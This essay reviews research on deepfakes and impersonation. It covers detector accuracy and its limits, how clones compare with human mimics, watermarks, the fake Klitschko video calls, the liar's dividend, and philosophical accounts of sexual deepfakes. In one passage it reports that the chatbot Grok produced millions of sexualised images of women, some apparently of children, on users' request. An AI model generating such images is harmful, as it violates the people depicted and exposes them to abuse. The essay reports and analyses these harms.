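*SENTRY* (2026) describes a real-time speech detector with an equal error rate of 1.25 per cent on one collection of synthetic speech and 5.05 per cent on part of ASVspoof 2019, a standard test. These results are close to a best case, because the detector was trained on speech from the same programs that made the fakes, all of which date from 2020 or earlier. The paper's results for individual programs also use a separate threshold for each one, whereas a bank needs a single threshold because it doesn't know which program a caller is using.

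ASVspoof 2019 has become too easy to be informative. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested six detectors on 1,000 recordings sampled from it, and all six had an AUC above 0.978. In a separate comparison across three collections, detectors that did well on controlled tests did not always do well on fakes gathered from the internet.

Detectors usually do worse on generators they were not trained on. Some of the clearest recent measurements concern sounds other than speech. *Echoes* (2026) trained a detector of AI-generated music on 11 of 12 generators and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each generator. The equal error rate averaged 22.33 per cent, 7.3 points higher than on familiar generators. The gap was two or three points for some generators and more than ten for others, presumably because some leave similar traces. *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026),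 on fake background noise, had more encouraging results. In one part of the contest, two basic detectors had error rates of 19 and 20.1 per cent on the hardest new generator, but systems that combined several detectors handled it reliably.

Fakes that people have actually circulated are even harder to detect. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a collection of such fakes, mostly from social media. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the AUC of leading audio detectors was about 50 per cent lower on this collection than on earlier tests, enough to reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing. The Deepfake-Eval-2024 paper reports a similar fall for video. Commercial detectors did better than free ones, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The collection lacks speech from some newer generators, and most detection research uses calm, read speech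 rather than the urgent speech of a scam call.

Compression could make detection harder, because phone networks and websites discard detail that listeners hardly notice but that may contain traces of synthesis. The ASVspoof organisers tested this in 2021. The best entry had an equal error rate of 1.32 per cent on speech sent through phone systems and 15.64 per cent on speech compressed as it would be online. They attributed the worse result mainly to unfamiliar source recordings, since the entries handled compression itself fairly well. Live calls are also difficult because most detectors are designed for complete recordings, whereas a bank clerk needs an answer while the caller is still talking.

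Developers of generators can also adapt to detectors. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a contest that rewards this. Teams synthesise 480 sentences in the voices of 16 people, and their score is the quality of the speech multiplied by its ability to evade detectors. A criminal could do something similar in private by testing clips against a public detector until one passes. Kleemann's *Deepfakes* (2023), a paper for a German foreign-policy institute, therefore recommends using varied detection methods and keeping some secret.

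### How often experts accept a human forgery

How well people detect imitation by other people depends heavily on the task. In a 2001 study by Moshe Kam and colleagues, professional document examiners accepted about 0.5 per cent of forged signatures and rejected about 7 per cent of genuine ones. Laypeople accepted 6.5 per cent of the forgeries and rejected 26 per cent of the genuine signatures. In 2014 David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6 per cent of the correct ones, and experienced officers did no better than new ones. Document examiners can spend hours on a signature and decline to give an opinion, while passport officers have to decide within seconds.

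Forensic voice experts have learned to distrust accuracy figures from favourable tests. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lawrence Kersta reported in 1962 that people could identify speakers with 99.65 per cent accuracy by comparing spectrograms by eye. His test used samples from the same period and always included the right speaker among the candidates. A classified Bell Laboratories report from 1944 had been more cautious, warning that microphones, emotion and disguise all change a voice's spectrogram. Experts have since rejected Kersta's method, although American law still lists a "voice print" as an example of unique biometric data. Deepfake detectors also get their best results on test recordings that closely resemble their training recordings.

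### What a mimic cannot change

Yang and colleagues, following the phonetician Francis Nolan, explain a voice as the product of constraints set by the physical properties of the vocal tract and choices made by the speaker. A mimic can copy many of another person's choices, such as accent, rhythm, melody and favourite phrases. He can also alter his pitch and the way his vocal folds vibrate, two of the features that matter most in the studies of professional impressionists cited in *Faked Speech Detection with Zero Prior Knowledge* (2022). But the length of his throat and the shape of his mouth limit the resonances he can produce in every vowel. Listeners may not mind the wrong resonances if the rhythm and accent are right, but speaker-verification software measures the resonances too.

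Amateur mimics gain very little against speaker verification software. In *Voice Mimicry Attacks Assisted by Automatic Speaker Verification*, Vestman, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019) searched 7,365 recorded speakers for the voices closest to those of six volunteers. The volunteers then tried to imitate those speakers, but their scores generally came no closer to the target's. *Can We Use Speaker Recognition Technology to Attack Itself?* (2018) reports that imitation even lowered the scores of people whose natural voices were already close to the target's. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) reviews other experiments in which mimics raised their average scores, but not above the target's own.

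Professional impressionists do better. In *Detection and Evaluation of human and machine generated speech in spoofing attacks* (2020), Gao, Lian and colleagues tested a speaker verification system on television clips of impressionists imitating politicians. The system's equal error rate was 1.71 per cent when it compared the politicians' real voices with one another, and 11.42 per cent when it had to tell the politicians from their impressionists. When the researchers compared each performer's impressions of different politicians, the system mostly judged them to be one speaker, which suggests that the performer's own voice was still recognisable.

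### Why a clone passes the same test

Unlike a human impersonator, a voice clone has no vocal tract that could reveal the imitation. Cloning programs start from an embedding of the target's voice, often produced by an encoder taken from a speaker-verification system. The clone therefore copies much the same features that verification software measures.

Gao's team ran the same system on 13 methods of speech synthesis and voice conversion. Nine produced equal error rates above 20 per cent, and a few came close to 50, which is no better than guessing. The other four were no more successful than the human impressionists. The comparison is rough, because the human clips came from television and the synthetic ones from a laboratory collection. The methods also date from 2019 or earlier, so current clones would probably do better against the same system. Still, the study is the most direct evidence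 that machines can defeat an identity check that stops most human mimics.

Gao and colleagues argued that machine speech is also too regular, because living vocal folds never vibrate at a perfectly even rate. Sun and colleagues add that models trained to minimise their average error tend to produce a more typical voice, losing some of the speaker's peculiarities. These models may also get the accent wrong on rare words. Detectors can look for these faults, but in one study that Sun's team cites, listeners recognised genuine speech as human more often than several detectors did, and caught some robotic fakes that the detectors missed.

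Whether voice clones are harder to detect than human mimics depends on which check people use. Clones are harder to expose by comparing voices, but a detector of synthetic speech may catch a clone and can't catch a mimic. A bank that uses both checks is better protected than one that uses only one, provided it can tolerate the false alarms.

### Watermarks and signed records

Some developers add a watermark to a generator's output so that they don't have to search for accidental faults. A watermark is a pattern too faint for people to notice but recognisable to matching software. In speech, the generator might slightly raise or lower the energy at certain frequencies according to a secret key. The software can distinguish this pattern from chance over several seconds of sound.

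A signed provenance record documents where a file came from. A camera or editing program attaches the file's history and signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check whether the file has changed since. Kleemann describes the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes these records and counts Adobe, the BBC, Nikon and Reuters among its members.

Neither method would expose a human mimic. Nobody can build a watermark into a person's voice. A signing camera filming the man who played France's defence minister in a silicone mask would have produced a valid record, because he really was sitting in front of it. As Kleemann notes, such a record shows where a file came from and any changes to it, but doesn't guarantee that the scene is what it seems.

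A watermark is good evidence that a particular program made a recording, but not that anyone meant to deceive, since a company might use the same program, with the speaker's consent, to dub a training film. A missing watermark shows almost nothing, because the recording may be genuine, a mimic may have made it, or a forger may have used a program that adds no mark. The first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion added its watermark in a separate step, which users could remove by deleting a line of code. Forgers can also damage some watermarks by playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again.

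Kleemann accepts that people can remove labels but expects few to have the skill. This is a reasonable argument for marking the output of commercial services, as the EU's AI Act now requires, since many offenders use the most convenient tool. The argument is weaker for organised gangs, which need only one member who can install a program that doesn't add watermarks.

### The false mayor of Kyiv

In June 2022 someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, held video calls with several European mayors. Michael Ludwig of Vienna suspected nothing and publicised the conversation. José Luis Martínez-Almeida of Madrid became suspicious and hung up within minutes. The call with Franziska Giffey, the mayor of Berlin, lasted about half an hour. Her spokeswoman told the German broadcaster DW that the first 15 minutes had been completely unremarkable. Then the caller complained that Ukrainian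 refugees were cheating the benefits system, and asked for help sending young men home to fight and for advice on holding a gay pride parade in wartime Kyiv.

Giffey's office announced that the call had apparently been a deepfake, and Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, also blamed professional deepfake technology. Within two days the journalist Daniel Laufer had found the source of the pictures. Meyer (2022) reports in *A faked version of Kyiv leader Klitschko fooled mayors across Europe* that five published images of the call matched the background and facial expressions in frames of a real interview, which Klitschko had given in April and which was available on YouTube. Laufer suggested that the impostors had cut the interview into snippets and played them during the call, and that the mayors had blamed any awkward jumps on a poor connection. Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer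 science, agreed that the call was not a deepfake.

Two Russian comedians then claimed responsibility, according to Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022). *Vovan and Lexus* (2022), from ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, identifies them as Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, known as Vovan and Lexus, who had a record of such calls. In 2021 several European politicians said that a deepfake of the Russian opposition figure Leonid Volkov had fooled them. The Verge's *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters* reports that, according to the pair, Stolyarov resembles Volkov and had used make-up and camera angles that obscured his face. It also points out that being fooled by advanced AI is less embarrassing than being fooled by two men with a convincing e-mail.

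The evidence against a Klitschko deepfake is strong but incomplete. Laufer worked from still images, and an early explainer, Stol.it's *Deep Fake wie Fälschungen mit künstlicher Intelligenz funktionieren*, suggested that software had matched the lips in the old interview to the caller's words in real time. The matching facial expressions count against this theory. The impostors also had little need for such software, because "Klitschko" asked to speak Russian through an interpreter, and mayors listening to the translation had less reason to watch his lips.

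A briefing for the Austrian Parliament left open whether the people who posed as Klitschko in calls to European mayors had used technology or an actor, but OECD's *Deepfake Klitschko Impersonation Deceives European Mayors* (2022), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the calls to AI. Deepfake counts based on such databases may therefore include some impersonations done without AI.

A deepfake detector would probably not have helped the mayors. If Laufer is right, the footage showed the real Klitschko, and the detector would have correctly found no generated face. There were other clues. Klitschko had lived in Hamburg and spoke fluent German, so he needed no interpreter in Berlin. The European Conservative's *Russian Pranksters Call European Mayors* notes that he was wearing winter clothes in June, and that the invitation to Madrid came from an address at ukr.net, whereas Ukrainian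 government addresses end in gov.ua. Berlin learned for certain from the Ukrainian side that Giffey had not spoken to Klitschko, and checking with the person supposedly on the call works against any method of impersonation.

### Finding the person responsible

Even if investigators can show that a machine made a recording, they still have to find the person who used it. They can compare a mimic's recorded voice with a suspect's, but a clone made from a typed script contains none of the typist's voice. Voice conversion falls in between. It copies the target's timbre more reliably than the target's accent, so some of the fraudster's own speech may survive.

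But police rarely need the voice to find an impostor. Investigators used phone companies' records to trace the false Biden calls of 2024 to a firm in Texas, and a political consultant later admitted to commissioning them. The men accused in the New York chief-executive fraud allegedly used AI, and police arrested them within about two years of the first alleged theft. Commercial cloning services may also hold a customer's payment details and the uploaded voice sample, which help investigators. A forger who runs a free program on his own computer leaves no such records. Nobody appears to have compared how often police catch impersonators who use AI and those who don't, so the claim that AI users are harder to find is plausible but untested.

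Knowing who was responsible may not stop further impersonation. Kuznetsov and Stolyarov publish their calls under their stage names, and the Russian state gave them a medal in 2024. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, they were still impersonating people in March 2026, when they posed as advisers to the German chancellor, with Stolyarov wearing a fake moustache and calling himself Adolf.

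### A gap that moves with each generation

If new clones really were harder to detect than mimics, a legislature might punish AI impersonation more severely to make up for the lower risk of being caught. If the chance of conviction falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the penalty has to double to keep the expected punishment the same.

This reasoning supports a higher penalty for any method that is hard to detect, whether or not it uses AI. American sentencing guidelines already allow longer sentences for frauds that use "sophisticated means", which can cover a clone, a shell company or an elaborate disguise. A fixed increase for AI would be too harsh for a crude clone that every detector catches, and it would miss a human mimic whom no deepfake detector can catch. The case for it would also change over time, because a clone that evades detectors when a fraudster makes it may be easy to recognise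 by the time of the trial, and the next generation may evade them again.

*Carpenter*, the phone-location case, rested on a fall in the cost of surveillance that was unlikely to reverse. But imitation can become easier or harder to detect, so detectability is a poor basis for a permanent distinction between machine and human imitation. It could still justify rules that officials revise regularly, as the Treasury revised its limits on pictures of banknotes after Congress gave it that power.

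The supplier of a voice-cloning program can mark its output and, if the program runs on the supplier's computers, record who used it. Human mimicry involves no such supplier. This difference remains whether generators or detectors are ahead, and it could justify duties for companies that sell cloning tools, whether or not the law treats a cloned voice as a worse wrong than a mimicked one.

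## Does cheap imitation make people doubt genuine recordings?

A watermark can help people recognise a fake, but it doesn't help someone whose genuine recording nobody believes. Doubt about genuine recordings is the leading candidate for an aggregate harm. One fake video of a senator harms the senator and the people who believe it. Thousands of fakes might also lead people to doubt real videos of senators, and then filming a senator taking a bribe would no longer expose him.

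### A check on what people say

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini warned that deepfakes could make people doubt genuine recordings, before convincing ones were common. Much of what we know comes from other people's testimony. She argues that relying on it is reasonable partly because people who keep passing on falsehoods get a reputation as liars or fools. Recordings add to this pressure to be truthful. Sometimes a tape corrects a particular lie. President Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape came out in 1974 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. More often, people describe public events more carefully because they know that somebody may have filmed them. Rini thinks this background pressure matters more than the occasional exposure.

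She expects the damage to begin with what she calls backstop crises. A damaging recording of a politician appears, he says it is a deepfake, experts argue for days over the movement of his lips, and most people end up believing the side they already supported. Whoever was right, viewers have seen that a politician can plausibly challenge a recording, so they wonder about the next one. Eventually people stop worrying that a recording will contradict them, and what they say becomes less reliable.

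Rini describes the loss as a change in the kind of evidence a video provides. She once saw a painting of a Sicilian temple she had visited and thought it looked wrong. A photograph showed that the painter had rearranged the view. If viewers come to treat a video as they treat a painting, it is only as reliable as the person who supplies it, and it can't settle a dispute when it is one person's word against another's.

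People have used Photoshop to doctor photographs for decades, and trust in photographs has not collapsed. Rini answers that anyone who doubts a photograph can ask for a video of the event, so video has supported trust in photographs, while nothing comparable supports trust in video. She also expects fakers to answer challenges by fabricating more evidence. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter, and said that none of the cameras present had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles. The second angle was convincing because nobody thought a forger could produce one overnight.

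### How fakes dilute the evidence

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that video is a special kind of evidence. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) he argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry, and he borrows a definition of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal R carries the information that S is true when

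P(R | S) > P(R | not-S)

which means that the signal is more likely if S is true than if S is false. The higher the first probability is relative to the second, the more information the signal carries. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) illustrates the idea with snakes. Predators avoid the bright stripes of venomous coral snakes. When harmless milk snakes evolve the same stripes, the stripes become a less reliable sign of venom, although the coral snakes have not changed.

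Suppose 100 of 1,000 officials take bribes, and somebody films nine of them doing it. If forgers make one convincing fake of an honest official, nine of the ten bribery videos are genuine. A viewer who can't tell which is fake should be 90 per cent sure that the official in any one of them is corrupt. If forgers make nine fakes of different honest officials, half the videos are genuine and she should be only 50 per cent sure. In Skyrms's terms, the ratio between the probability that a corrupt official appears in a bribery video and the probability that an honest one does has fallen from 81 to 9. She still learns something from a video, because without it she would have been only 10 per cent sure that the official was corrupt.

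Fallis puts the point more starkly in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), which quotes him as saying that once fakes are cheap and easy, videos will be "no more probative, than a drawing". In the example, a video would become worthless as evidence only if forgers made 81 fakes, or nine for every genuine recording. That ratio seems far off for footage of public officials in general, but it may be close for footage of a rumoured event that many people have a motive to fake.

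*Real Fakes* adds that fakes can deprive people of knowledge even when their beliefs stay true. If a viewer believes one of the nine genuine videos, her belief is true, but when half the videos are fake, it is true partly by luck.

### Photographs were always faked

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, denies that video ever let people see events for themselves. He compares a recording to a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed and maintained it, even if she never thinks about them. Someone who believes a news photograph likewise depends on a profession that punishes photographers who doctor their pictures. If he is right, deepfakes make an imperfect practice somewhat less reliable but don't change the kind of evidence a recording provides.

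He supports this with the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits that appeared to show ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert put the heads of Paris revolutionaries on the bodies of actors and sold the results as pictures of atrocities. American newspapers routinely touched up their photographs in the 1880s. Then reporters, and later news photographers, began to build their professional reputations on accuracy, and "fake" changed from a neutral trade term to an insult. The people who published photographs had agreed not to fake them, even though faking had not become any harder.

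Habgood-Coote's history is good evidence that faked recordings are not new. It is less reassuring about recordings without a publisher, because an anonymous uploader has no editor who can fire them. In a footnote, Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans prove what some people would not believe on their word alone. If viewers start to trust only videos that an established organisation vouches for, these witnesses will lose the most.

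Institutions can also demand evidence beyond a recording, which someone watching a clip on a phone cannot do. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that a filmed interview with the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, was genuine, arguing that famous people are often targets of deepfakes. A California judge rejected the argument and proposed that Musk say under oath whether he had spoken the words.

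*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* gives a different reason for optimism. Animal signals survive mimics because sender and receiver often want the same thing, a false signal may take more effort or resources to produce than an honest one, and animals may punish cheats. Photography has had similar protections. Most people who photograph a family party or a flat to rent want an accurate picture, and newspapers punish staff who alter photographs. But the paper also relied on deepfakes being hard to make. In 2022 a convincing one still took a powerful graphics processor, editing skill and a large stock of footage. Newer programs need far less of all three, so the case for optimism now depends mostly on shared interests and punishment.

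The same paper points out that animals respond to how harmful a mistake would be as well as to the number of fakes. Insects keep visiting flowers even if many contain no pollen, because a wasted visit does them little harm, but a few carnivorous flowers could be enough to put them off. By the same logic, people might keep believing videos of a stranger's holiday but stop trusting a relative's voice that asks for money.

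### A listening game, repeated

The best direct measurement of doubt comes from *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). In an online game, players judged whether each clip was real or fake and then learned the answer. The 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about genuine speech and the output of 138 speech-generating systems. Müller had run the same game for a 2021 study with 472 players and 13 systems. Between the two studies, players' accuracy on fakes changed little, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech but are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

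Their figures support only part of this. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have called more clips of both kinds fake, and so caught more fakes. In the first study, the players' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2. At that sensitivity, listeners who accepted only 64.1 per cent of the genuine clips would have caught about 80 per cent of the fakes. The players caught 71 per cent, because their d′ had fallen to about 0.9. At that lower sensitivity, with no bias toward either answer, they would have been right about 68 per cent of the time on both kinds of clip. So about five points of the 8.6-point fall occurred because real and fake speech had become harder to tell apart, and fewer than four because players had become readier to say "fake". This calculation is rough, because it treats all the players as one listener.

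Even the smaller shift may have other causes. The genuine clips in the two studies came from different collections. One of the new sources consists of one woman reading books aloud. Developers have long used these recordings to train speech generators, so many synthetic voices resemble hers. The mix of clips may also have led players to answer "fake" more often. Müller and Choong designed the game to play a genuine clip half the time, but the overall accuracy they report, 68.7 per cent, fits their other two figures only if about 65 per cent of the judgments concerned fakes. Players who learned the answer after every clip could have noticed that "fake" was the better guess.

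The players had also chosen to take part, were mostly young and heard only English. Lavan's listeners, who judged recent voice clones, still tended to answer "human". It is plausible that people have become warier of genuine speech, but the game doesn't establish it.

### Why most accusations would be wrong

A small rise in suspicion can matter because most recordings are genuine. Suppose a listener as accurate as the players in 2026 hears 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake. She catches 71 of the fakes but also wrongly rejects about 3,554 genuine recordings, so she is right about 2 per cent of the times she says "fake". With the 2021 figures, she would catch 73 fakes and wrongly reject about 2,700 genuine recordings, making her right 2.6 per cent of the time. The 2026 listener therefore rejects about 850 more genuine recordings and catches two fewer fakes. False alarms are a problem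 for any imperfect test for something rare, including the bank's deepfake detector.

Outside an experiment, few people suspect a third of the recordings they hear. Without prompting, Groh's listeners voiced suspicion of 9 per cent of genuine clips and 13 per cent of fakes. At those rates, a listener who heard the same 10,000 recordings would doubt about 890 genuine ones and 13 fakes. That is far fewer than a third of the recordings, but only about 1.4 per cent of those she doubted would be fake.

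The result changes when fakes are common. If half of the unexpected calls in which a chief executive seems to request a secret payment are fraudulent, a listener as accurate as the 2026 players will be right two times in three when they judge a call fake. Doubt is sensible for an unusual request for money but mostly mistaken for news footage in general. Public warnings to distrust everything people see and hear don't account for this difference.

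### The liar's dividend

Mistaken doubt helps people who have something to hide. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend in 2019. Rini quotes their prediction that, as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, some people will try to escape responsibility by calling genuine recordings deepfakes.

Politicians were already dismissing damaging recordings and images as fakes made by older methods. In 2017 Jim Fouts, the mayor of an American city, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. The same year, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos".

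Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. Their five experiments, run between February 2021 and November 2022, included more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants read a transcript and others watched the video. The politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed that it is hard to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. To measure support, the researchers asked participants whether they would back, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows how much each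 claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations. Political psychologists usually regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Form of the scandal | "Hard to know what is true" | "My opponents are behind this" |
|---|---|---|
| Text, 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, 2021 | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Video, 2022 | No reliable effect | 0.14 |

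In 2021, 44 per cent of participants who read a text report of the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false claim that the report was misinformation. The politician's gain disappeared in a further experiment when a fact-check followed the claim.

The lie mostly failed when participants had watched the politician on video. Claiming that nobody can know what is true, the excuse Rini feared, did not help these politicians. In 2021 and 2022, recordings therefore still served the purpose she describes. But participants in 2022 had seen few convincing fake videos, so they had less reason than viewers today to believe a politician who dismissed a real video as a deepfake.

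Schiff and colleagues also expected the lies to reduce trust in the media, but generally found no such effect. People who read a false claim of misinformation also did not consistently believe the scandal less, even when they supported the politician more. Perhaps the claim gave supporters an excuse to stay loyal without changing what they thought had happened. A claim of misinformation was at least as effective as a simple denial, but politicians could always deny things, so part of the dividend has little to do with fakes. If trust in recordings does erode, it will probably do so over years of repeated disputes, as Rini predicts, and a single survey experiment can't detect that.

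### Denials in 2025 and 2026

Since these experiments, politicians have begun to blame AI by name. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House. Officials told reporters it showed a contractor doing maintenance. President Trump then said the video was probably AI-generated, and joked that he might blame AI if something really bad happened. The same week he published footage of an American strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that AI had produced the footage, although initial checks by Reuters found no sign of manipulation.

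Neither denial was very successful. Trump's own staff had already explained the White House video, and the US government openly took responsibility for the strike. Other sources settled both disputes, which supports Habgood-Coote's view that trust doesn't rest on the recording alone.

People can also doubt genuine recordings when no liar benefits from the doubt. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread online that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead and that a video of him speaking was AI-generated, because he seemed to have six fingers in one frame. Netanyahu replied with a video from a café in which he showed his hands. Rini thought this kind of corroboration would stop persuading people once anyone could fake a second recording overnight.

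In these cases, powerful people use the excuse and members of the public come up with it on their own. Nobody measured what people believed before and after, so the cases don't show how often it works.

### Could mimics have done this?

Politicians have been able to blame recordings on impressionists since the tape recorder was invented. Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, came close to doing this in 2018, after a reporter recorded him sexually harassing her. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard it through his own body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned.

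Before cloning, a civil servant's claim that a recording was fake was a weak excuse, because hardly any mimic could have imitated that particular person. In the bribery video example, there would have been almost no fakes except of presidents and film stars. Cloning removed that limit, so an obscure official can now make an excuse that was once plausible only for the famous.

Comparing a single human impersonation with a matching AI one doesn't reveal this difference. A mimic's tape of Fukuda would have given other people the same small reason to doubt recordings as a clone of his voice would. But there could never have been enough mimics to make it reasonable to doubt recordings in general.

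Human skill still contributes to the doubt. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote observes that the best deepfakes of the time relied on talented impersonators who already looked like their targets. The comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice for a famous deepfake of Barack Obama. European mayors who spoke to a false Vitali Klitschko blamed a deepfake, but the trick probably used old interview footage. People may therefore have grown more afraid of AI because of deceptions that did not involve it.

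### Fakes, or talk about fakes?

The viewer of the bribery videos has to estimate how many are forged, mostly from news reports and warnings. If there are nine genuine videos and one fake, but she believes there are nine fakes, she will be only 50 per cent confident in a video that deserves 90 per cent. Exaggerated talk about deepfakes can therefore do the same damage as deepfakes, and a politician who says that nobody can know what is true is trying to raise her estimate.

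Gabon's government faced doubts about a recording before convincing deepfakes were common. In late 2018, after President Ali Bongo had a stroke, he appeared in a video that some opponents called machine-generated. The video was probably genuine, and Bongo later reappeared in public, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to an attempted coup.

In experiments cited by Schiff and colleagues, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to think that real videos were fake, and did not help them recognise the fakes. People can find faults in ordinary footage, and a warning gives them a reason to look. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, about a third of those who saw only genuine videos found faults in them.

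*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* analyses nearly 4,900 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation in them came from people who called genuine footage a deepfake, and some users believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. The known deepfakes of the war were poor, and most viewers quickly saw through the one in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told his troops to surrender.

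Actual fakes can still create doubt directly. In a 2020 study, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British people versions of the Obama deepfake. The deceptive versions left more people unsure than a version that revealed the trick, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less. Talk about fakes also depends on real cases, since warnings would soon lose their effect if no fakes appeared. But the talk can reach many more people than any fake, and one well-publicised fraud can make millions suspicious.

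This makes the harm hard to legislate against. A law against deepfakes would reduce the number of forgeries, but it would not apply to an official who calls a genuine recording fake, because he isn't impersonating anyone. The First Amendment might protect his lie, as it protected Xavier Alvarez's false claim that he had received the Medal of Honor.

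## Can an imitation wrong someone when nobody is deceived?

Many deepfakes don't depend on deceiving anyone, unlike fraud or a liar's claim that a real recording is fake. Visitors to a website that advertises fake sexual videos of actresses know that the actresses didn't make them, yet the women still object. Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, analyse deepfakes as failures of honesty, which fits the false video call at Arup. But dishonesty doesn't explain what is wrong with a sexual video that its maker openly calls fake, or with a labelled recording in which a dead comedian tells new jokes.

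### The scale of sexual deepfakes

In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it counted online were pornographic. *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) reports that nearly all of these put women's faces on performers' bodies. New Statesman (2025) gives a later figure of 98 per cent. These percentages leave out private files and fraudulent calls, and count videos rather than victims. Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said somebody had made or shared fake sexual images of them.

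At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs the women had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the requests, so its total includes pictures of invented people and edits of photographs that were already revealing. X restricted the feature in January 2026. The request was often visible beside the picture, under the woman's own post, so onlookers knew the picture was fake.

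### A private fantasy and a private file

Philosophers have tried to isolate the wrong by imagining a deepfake that can't deceive or distress anyone. The best-known attempt is Carl Öhman's "pervert's dilemma", which John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) helped to popularise. Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman from videos she has posted. She can never find out, and nobody else can ever see it. Öhman points out that three plausible claims about this case conflict with one another.

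1. It is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without her consent.
2. It is normally acceptable to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent.
3. When nobody else can ever see or learn of the deepfake, no morally relevant difference separates it from the fantasy.

Öhman's solution is to distinguish the single file from the practice. A hidden file, on its own, is no worse than a fantasy. But the practice helps reduce women to sexual objects, even though removing any one file would change nothing. He therefore treats sexual deepfakes as an aggregate harm, in the sense used earlier. This would explain why a deepfake of an actress seems worse than one of a powerful male politician.

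In *Deepfakes at face value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) replies that if the victim were a rich, white, heterosexual man, most people would still think someone had wronged him. He rejects the third claim instead. A fantasy stays in the mind, but the man with the deepfake has made something outside his mind by turning the woman's face into a performance she never gave. Kirkpatrick compares him to a creditor who steals a debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly the £50 he is owed. The creditor has made a decision that belonged to the debtor. Kirkpatrick argues that people similarly have an interest in being the sole author of what their face and voice appear to do.

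This explains the wrong only to people who already feel there is one. Kirkpatrick concedes this and calls the disagreement over private deepfakes "a genuine intuition stalemate". Evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because the example rules out every observable effect.

Benn relies less on that example and starts from real photographs. If a hidden camera films guests having sex in a rented flat, the guests are wronged even though they consented to the sex, so sexual images require separate consent. She then argues that an image can be "of" someone either because it looks like her or because it was made from a photograph of her. A sexual deepfake is usually of someone in both ways, and it would still be made from her photograph if editing made her unrecognisable. So it requires her consent, and clicking "accept" on a website's terms does not provide it.

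The argument doesn't depend on AI. Benn points out that Victorian portrait studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and she sees no sharp line between an undoctored photograph and a doctored one. The link between an image and the person photographed must end somewhere, since nobody needs permission to copy the colour of one pixel, but she leaves open where.

### A right over one's own face

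*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) gives an earlier and more ambitious account that covers deepfakes of speeches and endorsements as well as sexual ones.

1. Nobody may treat another person merely as a means, because people have wills of their own.
2. A person's face and voice are part of who she is, to herself and to others.
3. A deepfake uses digital copies of her face or voice to show her, realistically, doing or saying something.
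4. If she would object to being shown that way, the deepfake violates her right to "digital self-representation".

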